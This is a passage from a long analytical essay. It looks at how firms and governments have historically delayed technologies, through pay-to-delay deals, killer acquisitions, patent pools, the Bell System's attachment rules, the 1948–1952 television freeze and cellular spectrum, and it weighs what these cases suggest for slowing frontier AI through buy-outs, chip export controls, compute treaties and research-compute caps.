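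Some payments may no longer be made in cash. The law firm WSGR counted 23 agreements on eight drugs between fiscal 2018 and 2021 that capped how much the generic company could sell. A company that may sell only a little has no reason to cut its price, so a cap can give it a share of the brand's profit without a cash payment. Hospitals and insurers allege that this happened with the cancer drug Revlimid. They say its maker, Celgene, split the market with generic companies, which could then charge high prices too. On 29 September 2026 the judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *In re Revlimid & Thalomid Purchaser Antitrust Litigation* (2026) refused to dismiss the parts of the case he took up. At this stage a judge has to assume that the allegations are true, so the plaintiffs have yet to prove anything. In another case, Law360's *3rd Circ. Upholds Dismissal Of Lipitor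 Pay-To-Delay Case* reports that an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit over the cholesterol drug Lipitor because the plaintiffs lacked standing.

### Buying the challenger and closing its project

A company can also buy a challenger. In the early 2000s Acthar, a treatment for infantile spasms, gave Questcor a monopoly on a type of hormone drug. In 2013 Questcor bought the American rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission later alleged that Questcor had "thwarted a nascent challenge" to its monopoly.

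To find out how common this is, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, tracked 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010, even after the projects changed owners. They counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project for the same condition that worked by the same biological mechanism, such as another calcium channel blocker for high blood pressure. About a quarter of the purchased projects overlapped.

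After a purchase, a drug project that overlapped with the buyer's own products was 23.4% less likely to show development activity in a given year than a project whose buyer had no competing drug. The chance was about 13% a year instead of 17.5%. The two groups had looked similar before the sale. The gap was widest where few competing drugs existed, and the economists could not detect it in more crowded markets. It was also smaller when the buyer's own patent was within five years of expiring. Both patterns fit the replacement effect, because a buyer with little profit to protect has little reason to stop developing a substitute.

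Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the purchases in their sample, or about 46 to 63 a year, were killer acquisitions, in which the buyer wanted to end the project. Deals between companies with overlapping products also clustered just below the price at which buyers must notify antitrust officials, which suggests that buyers were trying to avoid review.

"Killer Acquisitions" tested several innocent explanations for why buyers dropped the drug projects they acquired. Buyers might keep the best of a company's several projects and drop the rest, but the effect was larger when the company had only one. Buyers might want the scientists more than the drug, but only 22% of the inventors went to work for the buyer, and they did not become more productive there. The projects also showed no decline before the sale, so buyers were not just picking up failures.

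The largest weakness is in the data. Companies seldom announce that they have dropped a drug, and the database recorded an ending for only 14% of projects, although more than 80% of drug projects fail. The economists therefore treated a lack of news about a project as a sign that it had been dropped. If companies with a competing drug just report less about the projects they buy, the estimate is too high. The economists also concede that the effect on society is ambiguous, since the hope of selling to a large company encourages people to start small ones.

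They also did not measure a delay. The buyers mostly stopped the overlapping projects immediately and permanently, and there was no sign that they deliberately slowed the ones they kept. How long patients waited depended on whether someone else developed an equivalent drug.

The Biden administration cited the study in 2021 when it called for tougher scrutiny of technology companies' acquisitions. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Are 'Killer Acquisitions' by Tech Giants a Real Threat to Competition?* casts doubt on that use of the study. The study's method depends on features of the drug industry, where every project has a stated disease and mechanism. Software products have no such labels, and a buyer that closes a start-up's app may use its code and engineers elsewhere.

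### Blocking with patents

#### Glassmaking machines

Michael Owens built the first fully automatic bottle-blowing machine, and from about 1904 his companies licensed it only to chosen manufacturers. The others faced ruin unless someone devised a different machine. Inventors responded with gob feeding, which dropped measured lumps of molten glass into moulds and was cheaper for some products. Blocking by a single patent holder had therefore sped up the search for an alternative.

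In response, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Hartford-Empire Co. v. United States* (1945), two patent holders, the machinery company Hartford and the Owens company, settled their patent disputes in 1924 and then combined to buy up all the other patents on feeders. The glassmaker Hazel-Atlas held out with feeders of its own design. Hartford sued, won in one appeals court and lost in another. Hazel-Atlas settled in 1932. It paid Hartford $1 million and agreed to royalties, but received a third of Hartford's net licensing income above $850,000 a year. Hazel-Atlas had been the most dangerous challenger, and like a generic drug maker, it now received a share of the monopoly's profits.

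By 1938 Hartford had more than 600 patents and its partners had over 240 more. Machinery licensed under the pool made 94% of the American glass containers produced with feeders and forming machines. Hartford told many licensees what they could make and how much, and refused some licences to keep prices up.

After a 112-day trial, the district court found that the companies had discouraged the invention of glassmaking machinery, and the Supreme Court upheld its findings of an illegal conspiracy. Neither court estimated how long the delay lasted. Automatic glassmaking itself had spread to nearly the whole industry, so the loss was whatever machines outsiders would have built, and nobody knows what those were.

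The justices softened the remedies by striking out two orders, one requiring the companies to license their patents free of charge and the other barring them from seeking patents they did not intend to use within four years. They held that a patent owner has no duty to use an invention or let others use it. A company acting alone can therefore still block a challenger by neither using nor licensing its patents, whereas Hartford lost because it had combined with other companies.

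#### Large nickel batteries

The claim that an oil company held back electric cars is much less certain. Carmakers began using nickel-metal hydride batteries in the 1990s, and Ovonic Battery, a subsidiary of Energy Conversion Devices, held important patents on them. The oil company Texaco bought General Motors' share of a joint battery venture in October 2000, and Chevron then took over Texaco. In March 2001 Ovonic sued Toyota and its battery suppliers over the batteries in the Prius hybrid, according to The Auto Channel's *Ovonic Battery Is Filing A Lawsuit Against Matsushita Battery* (2001). The parties settled for $30 million in July 2004. According to IPBiz's *Settlement of infringement suit related to batteries in Toyota Prius* (2004), $20 million of that went to Cobasys, a battery company jointly owned by Chevron's venture arm and Energy Conversion Devices.

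Those facts are well established. Critics also say that Cobasys used the patents to keep large batteries, the kind that can power a car without an engine, from anyone who wanted to build such a car. The settlement reportedly barred Toyota and Panasonic from selling these batteries for North American vehicles for some years. But the source is Wikipedia's *Patent encumbrance of large automotive NiMH batteries*, and versions of that article disagree on whether the limits lasted until 2007 or 2010.

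Cobasys did later let Panasonic's joint venture with Toyota sell batteries for certain North American vehicles, with royalties to Cobasys through 2014, according to EEPower's *Cobasys and Panasonic EV Energy Extend Cooperation*. *Energy Conversion Devices Announces Sale of Cobasys to SB LiMotive* (Shepard, 2009) reports that Chevron's side kept 80% of those future royalties when the owners sold Cobasys in 2009. Royalties rise with battery sales, so this arrangement fits ordinary patent licensing better than a plan to suppress the technology, though it doesn't rule out such a plan for the largest batteries. Either way, carmakers had turned to lithium-ion batteries by about 2010, so the patents could have delayed electric cars by a decade at most, and probably by much less.

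### Buying out frontier AI developers

If a leading AI company had the drug maker's profits, escaping competition would be worth 60 a year to it. Each challenger would want at least 20 to stop training new models, so the company could afford to pay three. Frontier AI has more challengers than that even without the Chinese developers, whose government could forbid a deal. Each challenger might earn less than 20 in a crowded market, but the last one left would compete only with the leader and could hold out for the full amount. AI also has no counterpart to the 180-day rule, which let a drug maker delay a whole queue of challengers by paying one. Paying off one AI competitor would instead encourage people to found others in the hope of being paid too.

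Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce what a buy-out is worth. Nobody can buy back a model once its developer has published it. Suppose free models limited the last commercial seller's earnings to 75 a year instead of 100, and it would still earn 40 under full competition. Escaping its competitors would then be worth only 35 a year, enough to pay one of them.

Buying AI companies to close them would cost even more because their researchers could leave and compete with the buyer. A drug company that buys a project gets the patent, so the inventors can't take the drug with them when they leave. Much of an AI company's knowledge is in its employees' heads, and California, where most of the leading American developers are based, doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining or founding a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. A buyer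 would have to keep paying the best researchers of every company it closed for as long as it wanted the delay to last.

Two deals in 2024 came close to buy-outs of model developers. In March Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection then stopped competing to build the best model and focused on business customers. In August Google hired the founders of Character.AI, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had quit Google in 2021 after it held back LaMDA. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license the start-up's technology, and Character.AI stopped training its own large models from scratch.

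Each deal removed a developer but probably slowed AI development very little. Shazeer became one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models, and Suleyman took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI. Most inventors in the drug study did not follow their projects to the buyer, whereas Google and Microsoft made these deals in large part to get the researchers. We can't know whether either start-up would have reached the frontier alone, though neither had Google's or Microsoft's computing power.

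A payment made for safety would also need a different source of money. The drug maker pays out of the high prices it keeps charging, but most of the benefit of a safer world goes to people outside the AI companies, so the most likely payer is a government. If the next model is worth 20 to its developer and the public values a delay at more than that, a government could pay slightly more than 20 and leave both sides better off. It would then face the same problem as the leading company, because any firm could claim to be about to train a frontier model and ask for the same payment. Officials would need to know which firms really could train one, and to inspect the firms they had paid.

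Payments between companies would face antitrust problems from the start. Courts applied the rule of reason to drug makers' payments because those payments settled real patent disputes, but they condemn a bare payment to stop competing per se. Congress could change that. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can slow development together. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that seek both safety rules and such an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

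## Control of an input that every builder needs

A company that controls something all its challengers need can slow them without their consent, whereas a company that pays challengers to wait needs each of them to accept the money. That input might be a network their products must connect to, a machine, or unpublished know-how. The company can refuse access, ration it, or make it so expensive and troublesome that few people bother.

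Such a delay lasts until the challengers find a substitute, or until a court or government makes the company share. Suppose ten chemical plants depend on a pump that only one firm makes, and the firm stops selling it. If another manufacturer needs four years to design an equivalent, the refusal can delay the plants by at most four years. The delay will be shorter if the plants have spare pumps or if someone has already started on a new design. A refusal also makes a substitute more valuable. When Michael Owens's companies kept their bottle machine from most glassmakers, inventors developed gob feeding as an alternative.

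### The Bell System's telephone lines

AT&T's contracts forbade customers to attach any equipment that the Bell System did not supply, which ruled out other firms' answering machines and even objects with no electronics. From 1921 a small company called Hush-A-Phone sold a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece and muffled the sound. AT&T noticed the product in the 1940s and threatened to disconnect customers who used it.

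Hush-A-Phone complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in December 1948. According to Showalter and Edelson, the commission found that the cup did no significant physical harm to the network, but it accepted AT&T's argument that muffling made calls worse and dismissed the complaint seven years after it was filed. In 1956 a federal appeals court overturned that decision, holding that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

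AT&T read the ruling narrowly and kept banning almost everything else, including the Carterfone, which linked a telephone to a two-way radio so that oil workers and ranchers could take calls in the field. Its maker sued under antitrust law, and the court referred the question to the FCC. In June 1968 the commission struck down the ban because it covered even devices that did not harm the telephone system. AT&T then let customers attach other firms' equipment, but only through a "protective device" that it supplied for $10 plus $2 a month. Companies that connected independent modems, which let computers exchange data over telephone lines, paid hundreds of dollars a year in these fees, which AT&T did not charge customers who rented its own modems. In 1975 the FCC wrote rules that let customers plug approved equipment straight into the network, and AT&T fought them in court until 1977.

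AT&T's safety argument had some merit. Badly made equipment could put dangerous voltages on a line or disturb other people's calls, and in 1970 a National Academy of Sciences panel agreed that uncontrolled connections could harm the network. But the panel thought that a certification programme could protect the network as well as AT&T's devices did, so the ban went much further than the danger required.

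#### How long the ban delayed modems

Bell Labs engineers built a modem in 1958 for an air defence system, and AT&T put one on sale the next year. Showalter and Edelson estimate that AT&T held off the connections that modems needed for about 30 years, and that it had its own modem technology for almost 20 of them. The 30-year figure requires counting from Hush-A-Phone's complaint, a decade before the first Bell modem. Even the 20-year figure measures how long the restriction lasted rather than how late modems arrived, because businesses could rent AT&T's modems throughout. They could also use acoustic couplers, which were slow cradles that played a modem's tones into an ordinary handset.

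Independent modems for business probably came five to ten years late, because many companies had computers by the mid-1960s and faced the extra charges until 1977. For households the delay may have been close to zero. Hayes, which made home modems popular, started soon after the rules took effect, but cheap home computers had also just gone on sale, in 1977. Answering machines were delayed longer, because small businesses could have used the phonograph models of the 1920s. After 1977 anyone could plug in an approved machine, and cheap cassettes and electronics helped make answering machines common in the 1980s.

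#### MCI and the local lines

AT&T used the same control against MCI, a competitor in long-distance service. In December 1963 MCI applied to build microwave relays between Chicago and St Louis. Every Bell company concerned objected, and MCI did not get its licences until August 1969. It still needed AT&T's local lines to reach its customers, and AT&T refused many connections. AT&T also filed restrictive terms with 49 state regulators at once, so that MCI would have to contest them one by one. In April 1974, after a court ruling in its favour, AT&T ordered its local companies to disconnect MCI's customers over a weekend. The FCC made it reconnect them within days.

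MCI had borrowed $64 million, and at one point in the dispute it was spending $2.4 million a month and had about $7 million in cash, less than three months' worth. AT&T lost nearly every important decision in these disputes, but each one took years, and a challenger could go bankrupt while it waited. The delay ended for good only when the Justice Department, which sued in November 1974, obtained a settlement that broke up the Bell System in 1984.

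### Standard Oil, IG Farben and synthetic rubber

Know-how can be as hard to replace as a network. In November 1929 Standard Oil of New Jersey, the largest American oil company, made a set of agreements with IG Farben, the German chemical combine. IG gave Standard the rights outside Germany to its process for turning coal and heavy oil into petrol, in exchange for Standard shares worth about $35 million. IG also agreed to stay out of the oil business outside Germany, and Standard agreed to give IG the lead in chemicals. In 1930 they set up a joint company, Jasco, for inventions that fell between the two fields.

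One of those was synthetic rubber. IG had developed a type called Buna, and American tyre companies wanted to know how to make it. IG would not tell them or Standard, because the German government was preparing for war, wanted its own supply of rubber, and did not allow IG to share the technical details. Standard still kept to the agreement, and in 1938 it gave IG information about butyl, a rubber that Standard's chemists had discovered the year before.

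When war began in Europe in September 1939, executives of the two companies met in The Hague. Standard took over the Buna patents for the United States and the British and French empires but did not receive the know-how that went with them. By 1940 the tyre maker Goodrich was selling tyres containing its own synthetic rubber, and in 1941 Standard sued it for infringing the patents.

Japan then conquered the plantations in Southeast Asia that supplied about nine-tenths of America's rubber. On 25 March 1942 Standard accepted a consent decree that opened its synthetic rubber patents to everyone, free of royalties for the rest of the war. Standard and several of its officers and affiliates also pleaded no contest to criminal charges and paid $50,000 in fines. The next day Thurman Arnold, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, told a Senate committee chaired by Harry Truman that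 the cartel was the main cause of the rubber shortage.

Standard answered that the agreements had helped the United States by bringing in German processes used to make aviation fuel and an ingredient of explosives, along with the legal right to make Buna. Buna cost several times as much as natural rubber before the war, so no company would have built large plants for it, regardless of the patents. Standard's president, William Farish, said the company had settled only to avoid a long court case in wartime.

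Standard had the better argument about delay. In 1941 the government approved only a small synthetic rubber programme, although it already had the means to do more. American factories made about 8,000 tons that year and more than 700,000 tons in 1944, and they could not have expanded so quickly if a lack of German know-how had been the main obstacle. With full access to that know-how from 1938, American companies might have gained one to three years of experience in small plants and started the wartime expansion with fewer problems to solve. Arnold had stronger evidence for the charge that Standard favoured a foreign partner, because Standard gave away what it knew about butyl and got no Buna know-how in return.

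IG Farben withheld Buna, its synthetic rubber, because the German government wanted to keep a strategic material from possible enemies. Once those enemies needed rubber badly enough to pay for their own research, the secret lasted only a few more years.

### Chip export controls on China

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to do something similar with the chips that train AI models. It has an unusually strong position. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. American rules also apply to foreign factories that rely on American technology. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands added their own restrictions on chipmaking machines.

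The rules on chips have changed repeatedly. After the first set, Nvidia made slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, which Washington banned a year later. Nvidia then designed an even weaker one, the H20. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the government received 25% of the revenue, and a January 2026 rule let officials approve such sales case by case. Washington has since also applied export rules to American companies' own models, suspending some in 2026.

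#### The gap between Chinese and American models

Estimates of China's lag behind the United States are similar. In late 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues judged in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. A year later, Amodei put the lag at 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, where it matched the closed models of six or seven months earlier. That compares open-weight and closed models in a single skill, so it is only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

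Nobody has measured how much of the lag the controls cause, but some arithmetic shows what a shortage of chips could do. Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Suppose that leading developers' compute grows at that rate, and that better methods also triple what each unit of compute achieves every year. Their effective compute then grows 7.5 times a year. A developer with the same methods but only a quarter of the compute would be behind by:

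lag in years = ln(4) ÷ ln(7.5) ≈ 0.69, or about eight months

If methods improved sixfold a year instead, the lag would be about six months. Having a quarter of the compute is therefore enough to explain the whole observed gap. Faster progress shortens the gap in months even if the chip shortage stays the same.

The controls may not explain all of this lag. Chinese models trailed American ones before October 2022, when Chinese companies could still buy any chip they wanted, and American companies have had more money. But Chinese developers learn from published research and can train on the answers of American models, a method called distillation, so their lag may be shorter than their compute alone would predict. The best evidence that the controls have some effect is a 2024 statement by Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, that money had never been the company's problem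 but the bans on advanced chips were.

#### Where the controls leak

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that several Chinese companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips before export rules tightened. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which drew worldwide attention, on chips that had been legal to export. But a stockpile quickly becomes small relative to new supply. Epoch AI estimates that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, so a stockpile equal to three months of worldwide sales would equal only about three weeks of sales 18 months later.

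The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with about 140,000 as its middle estimate. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad, which the export rules do not prevent.

China could end the delay by replacing foreign chips with its own. Chinese factories have no extreme ultraviolet machines, so they make their best chips with older equipment, which is slower and yields more defective chips. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. But the controls guaranteed Chinese chipmakers a market that they would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia, and in 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 even when the US government allowed it. When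 a country relaxes its export controls, its former customers may no longer want to depend on it.

### Algorithmic progress

For a pause, the most important gap in the control of compute is algorithmic progress, which researchers usually measure as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate of a threefold fall each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts it at about sixfold, and some forecasters now assume tenfold. Progress can also come in jumps. By the 2024 estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress.

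In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in models' capabilities. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of all progress to algorithms.

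Some gains in capability come after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Reinforcement learning probably produced much of the improvement.

Pretraining has also sped up. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for the evaluation group METR that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Other measures of capability have not accelerated nearly as much, and the loss figures alone don't show how much of the change came from better methods and how much from bigger training runs.

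Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits with his emphasis on algorithms once one asks where better methods come from. Researchers find them by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

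If AI models doubled a company's research labour and its compute stayed the same, progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast. To double the pace with labour alone, the company would need about 3.5 times as much labour. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research, but Tadepalli thinks AI's share is below half after counting the extra compute that Anthropic gave its researchers.

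*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns (2025)* reaches a stronger conclusion: in its model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The model assumes that experiments, not researchers, determine the speed of algorithmic progress, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. The main disagreement about what control of chips can achieve is whether such an explosion is possible. If AI researchers could find better methods with few experiments, freezing the supply of chips would not stop them.

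### How compute could carry a pause

Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) explain that chips are easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, which are easy to copy. An inspector can find a large data centre, count its chips and cut off its supply, and few companies make chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes two ways to regulate chips: governments can control where they go, or manufacturers can build controls into them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose combining such measures into a global "pause button" that would deny compute to dangerous training runs.

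American export controls slow one country while others continue, and they were not designed to support a pause. The United States would have to accept the same limits before it could use its position in the chip industry for that purpose.

#### The treaty proposal

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement that would do this. The United States and China would lead it, and others would join, under pressure from sanctions if necessary. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low enough that nobody could lawfully use the same methods to train a model equal to DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

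Governments would locate existing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could legally keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Inspectors would check that the chips at those sites were running existing models, not training new ones.

The limit of 16 chips shows how the parts of the proposal depend on one another. At half its top speed an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A small secret group could therefore cross the lower limit easily and the upper one only with patience. It would learn little from doing so today. But better methods would change what 10²⁴ operations can produce, as this table shows for a model that now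 takes 10²⁶:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until it takes 10²⁴ | Years until it takes 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 4.0 |

For this reason the treaty would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues call the ban regrettable but necessary, and think it is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Officials would interview these people and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs that the treaty allows.

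The table may overstate what small runs can achieve. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods help only at large scale. In his hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in one of 10²⁵. If most of the recent gains are of this kind, a secret group with 16 chips would benefit from only some of them. A ban on large runs would also make it hard to discover which methods work at that scale.

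On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute, since frontier models turn out to need less than people assumed. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered only "most" Claude models, so the strongest may have used more. He guessed that one of Anthropic's top models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods could repeat it with 10²⁶. That would still be 100 times the treaty's upper limit, so the disclosure weakens the case for a low threshold less than for a high one. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the 10²⁶ threshold in American rules had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, and that the company now recommends 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

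The treaty's drafters acknowledge other weaknesses. It leaves data centres standing, so a country that withdrew could quickly start a large training run. It also assumes that governments act before anyone has trained a dangerous model. After that, banning new training would not be enough, because the model's owner could run it on permitted chips, and inspectors would have to control that as well. The drafters judged in 2025 that the plan would work if governments adopted it then, but warned that delay could undermine it. That warning is more serious now that models do a large share of the leading laboratories' research. There is also no sign that Washington and Beijing are close to such a deal, and an agreement between those two alone would last only until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years.

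#### Caps on research compute

A government that did not want to ban training could limit how much compute companies use for research. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring each company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The company would have to publish its safety work, apart from approved exceptions. Regulators would then not have to decide which experiments count as safety research, because a company that passed off capabilities research as safety work would be giving the results to its competitors. Auditors with the same access as employees would check how the company used its chips.

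Such a cap could slow progress a great deal. In Tadepalli's formula, a tenfold cut in research compute reduces software progress to about 35% of its previous rate. This understates the effect, because a company with a tenth of the compute would also have less for training models with the methods it finds. In a simulation that included both effects, using a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model, progress slowed about sixfold, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. Nobody has tried such a cut, and the result depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving now and how much researchers rely on experiments. Forecasters have estimated that reliance partly by asking researchers.

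*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* also proposes a tax on research compute below the cap and a separate limit on each training run, in case a company finds a way around the main rule. Regulators would first need to know how companies divide their chips now. Anthropic began publishing how it divides its own in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives regulators a starting point for one developer.

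The cap would fail in ways that auditors find hard to detect. A company could generate a lot of training data before the rule took effect. It could hire an outside firm to pose as a paying customer and produce data, or it could train on its real customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would forbid the last two. Engineers could also keep reducing the computing power needed to run models, so the permitted 5% would go further. And a company with many skilled AI researchers might need fewer experiments than the formula assumes.

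OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limiting training results instead of chips. Each laboratory would agree not to push pretraining loss below a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that a limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't reflect and which could make models less safe. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with evidence of how well they evade monitoring and how much of the AI research they do.

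A cap that applied only to American companies would also use up their lead. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. If American companies were six months ahead and a cap made them six times slower while Chinese companies continued at full speed, the lead would shrink by five-sixths of a month every month and be gone in about seven months. The AI Futures Project expects the lead would last longer than that, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal.

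## Regulators that froze a technology

Export controls slow builders by cutting off their supplies. Officials can also freeze a technology by withholding licences or public money for a time. A freeze works only if builders can't do without the licence or money and an authority is able to withhold it.

The FCC could freeze new American television stations in 1948 because every station needed a frequency that only the commission could assign. It could also detect unlicensed broadcasts without inspectors, since anyone could pick them up. Airlines can't hide their flights from aviation officials either. University biologists could hide an experiment, but most depend on government grants. Frontier AI companies need no federal licence to train a model, so American officials would have to require one before they could withhold it.

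Officials can start a freeze with one order, but to end it they usually have to solve the problem that caused it. If a freeze depends on five independent problems, and officials have an 80% chance of solving each by the planned date, their chance of solving all five in time is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

### Television licences, 1948–1952

In 1945 the FCC gave television thirteen channels in the VHF band and assigned them to cities. According to *Fifties Television* (Boddy, 1993), a history of the industry, the commission admitted that these were too few for a nationwide, competitive service, which would have to expand into the higher UHF frequencies. Companies hesitated to build stations that might soon be obsolete. By the end of 1946, applicants had withdrawn 80 of the 158 applications made since the war. Applications surged only after March 1947, when the FCC rejected a plan by the network CBS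 for colour television in the UHF band.

Television stations on the same channel interfere with each other's pictures if they are too close. The 1945 rules kept them 200 miles apart, and stations on neighbouring channels 85. The industry wanted more stations in the biggest cities, and in May 1948 the FCC cut the distances to 150 and 75 miles, against its engineers' advice. Witnesses told the commission that the Cleveland and Detroit stations interfered with each other within two miles of the Detroit transmitter.

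On 30 September 1948, the FCC stopped deciding applications for new television stations, about 400 of which were pending. The FCC's *Eighteenth Annual Report* (1953) explains that evidence had cast doubt on the agency's table of channel assignments and that every new station would make the table harder to revise. Officials expected to fix the table in six to nine months.

#### How the questions multiplied

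In late 1948 the commission decided to reconsider colour too. In July 1949 it proposed new technical rules for all stations and a new table, which had to allow for stations in Canada, Mexico and Cuba. It dealt with colour first, opening hearings on rival systems that September. According to Prologue Magazine, the US National Archives' journal, the commission found RCA's equipment too complicated and its colours inaccurate, and it preferred CBS's system. It announced its decision in October 1950, and the dispute moved to the courts.

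The commission heard evidence on the technical rules, including the spacing of stations, only after that. Those hearings ended in January 1951, and in March it published another draft table. Broadcasting Telecasting (1951) reported that the commission's chairman, Wayne Coy, hoped to lift the freeze before its third anniversary that September, unless mobilisation for the Korean War used up the materials needed to build stations. Television Digest (1951), a trade newsletter, expected hardly any new stations before 1952. It reported that most would-be broadcasters objected above all to a plan to reserve channels for educational stations.

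In July 1951 the commission cancelled its planned oral hearings on the table and took written statements instead. It adopted the final plan on 11 April 1952, 42 months after the freeze began.

The commission could have moved faster by dropping the table and letting applicants ask for any channel that met general engineering standards, as some companies wanted. It refused in its *Sixth Report and Order* (1952), which the trade magazine *Broadcasting Telecasting* reprinted. It argued that a table would fit more stations into the band and keep channels for small towns that could not yet afford a station. Without a table, the commission might have had to settle hundreds of competing applications in a few enormous cases. These were good reasons for having a table, but they don't explain why the commission dealt with colour before spacing.

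#### Who gained

Companies that already had permits kept building stations. During the freeze, the number of stations on the air rose from 50 to 108, and the number of television sets rose from 1.2 million to 15 million. But 40 of the 63 markets with television had only one station, and half the nation had none, according to Time's *TV Thaw*. A station with no local competitor could charge advertisers more as its audience grew. The *Journal of the Society of Motion Picture and Television Engineers* reported that many small local stations ended the year with larger net profits than the networks.

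NBC and CBS, the two strongest networks, also gained from the freeze. Their weaker competitors, ABC and DuMont, could not find enough stations to carry their programmes and lost money throughout. DuMont's founder, Allen DuMont, accused CBS of raising the issue of colour television to prolong the freeze. He was not neutral, having lost heavily from the freeze, and CBS had been promoting colour since before it began. But CBS did profit from the delay, so it had little reason to speed up the hearings.

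The 1952 plan opened 70 UHF channels and made room for 2,053 stations in 1,291 communities, but it left most existing VHF stations where they were. Commissioner Robert Jones, dissenting, called this "a tremendous windfall" for their owners, since newcomers in the same cities would have to broadcast on UHF channels that few sets could receive.

The spacing problem was real, and the original estimate of six to nine months is a fair measure of the time needed to solve it. The freeze lasted almost three years longer than that. The Korean War might have held up some new stations from 1950 anyway, so the freeze probably delayed television by two to three years in the places that had to wait.

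### Cellular telephones, 1947–1983

The FCC never announced a freeze on cellular telephones. For decades it just didn't assign them any frequencies.

The older mobile telephone service, which began in 1946, used one powerful transmitter for a whole city, so each call took up a channel throughout the city. As late as 1976, the Bell System could serve only 545 subscribers in New York. A cellular network divides the city into small cells with weak transmitters, so callers in cells far enough apart can use the same channel. With 40 channels, the old system could carry 40 calls at once. A network of 100 cells that reused each channel in every seventh cell could carry about 100 × 40 ÷ 7, or 570.

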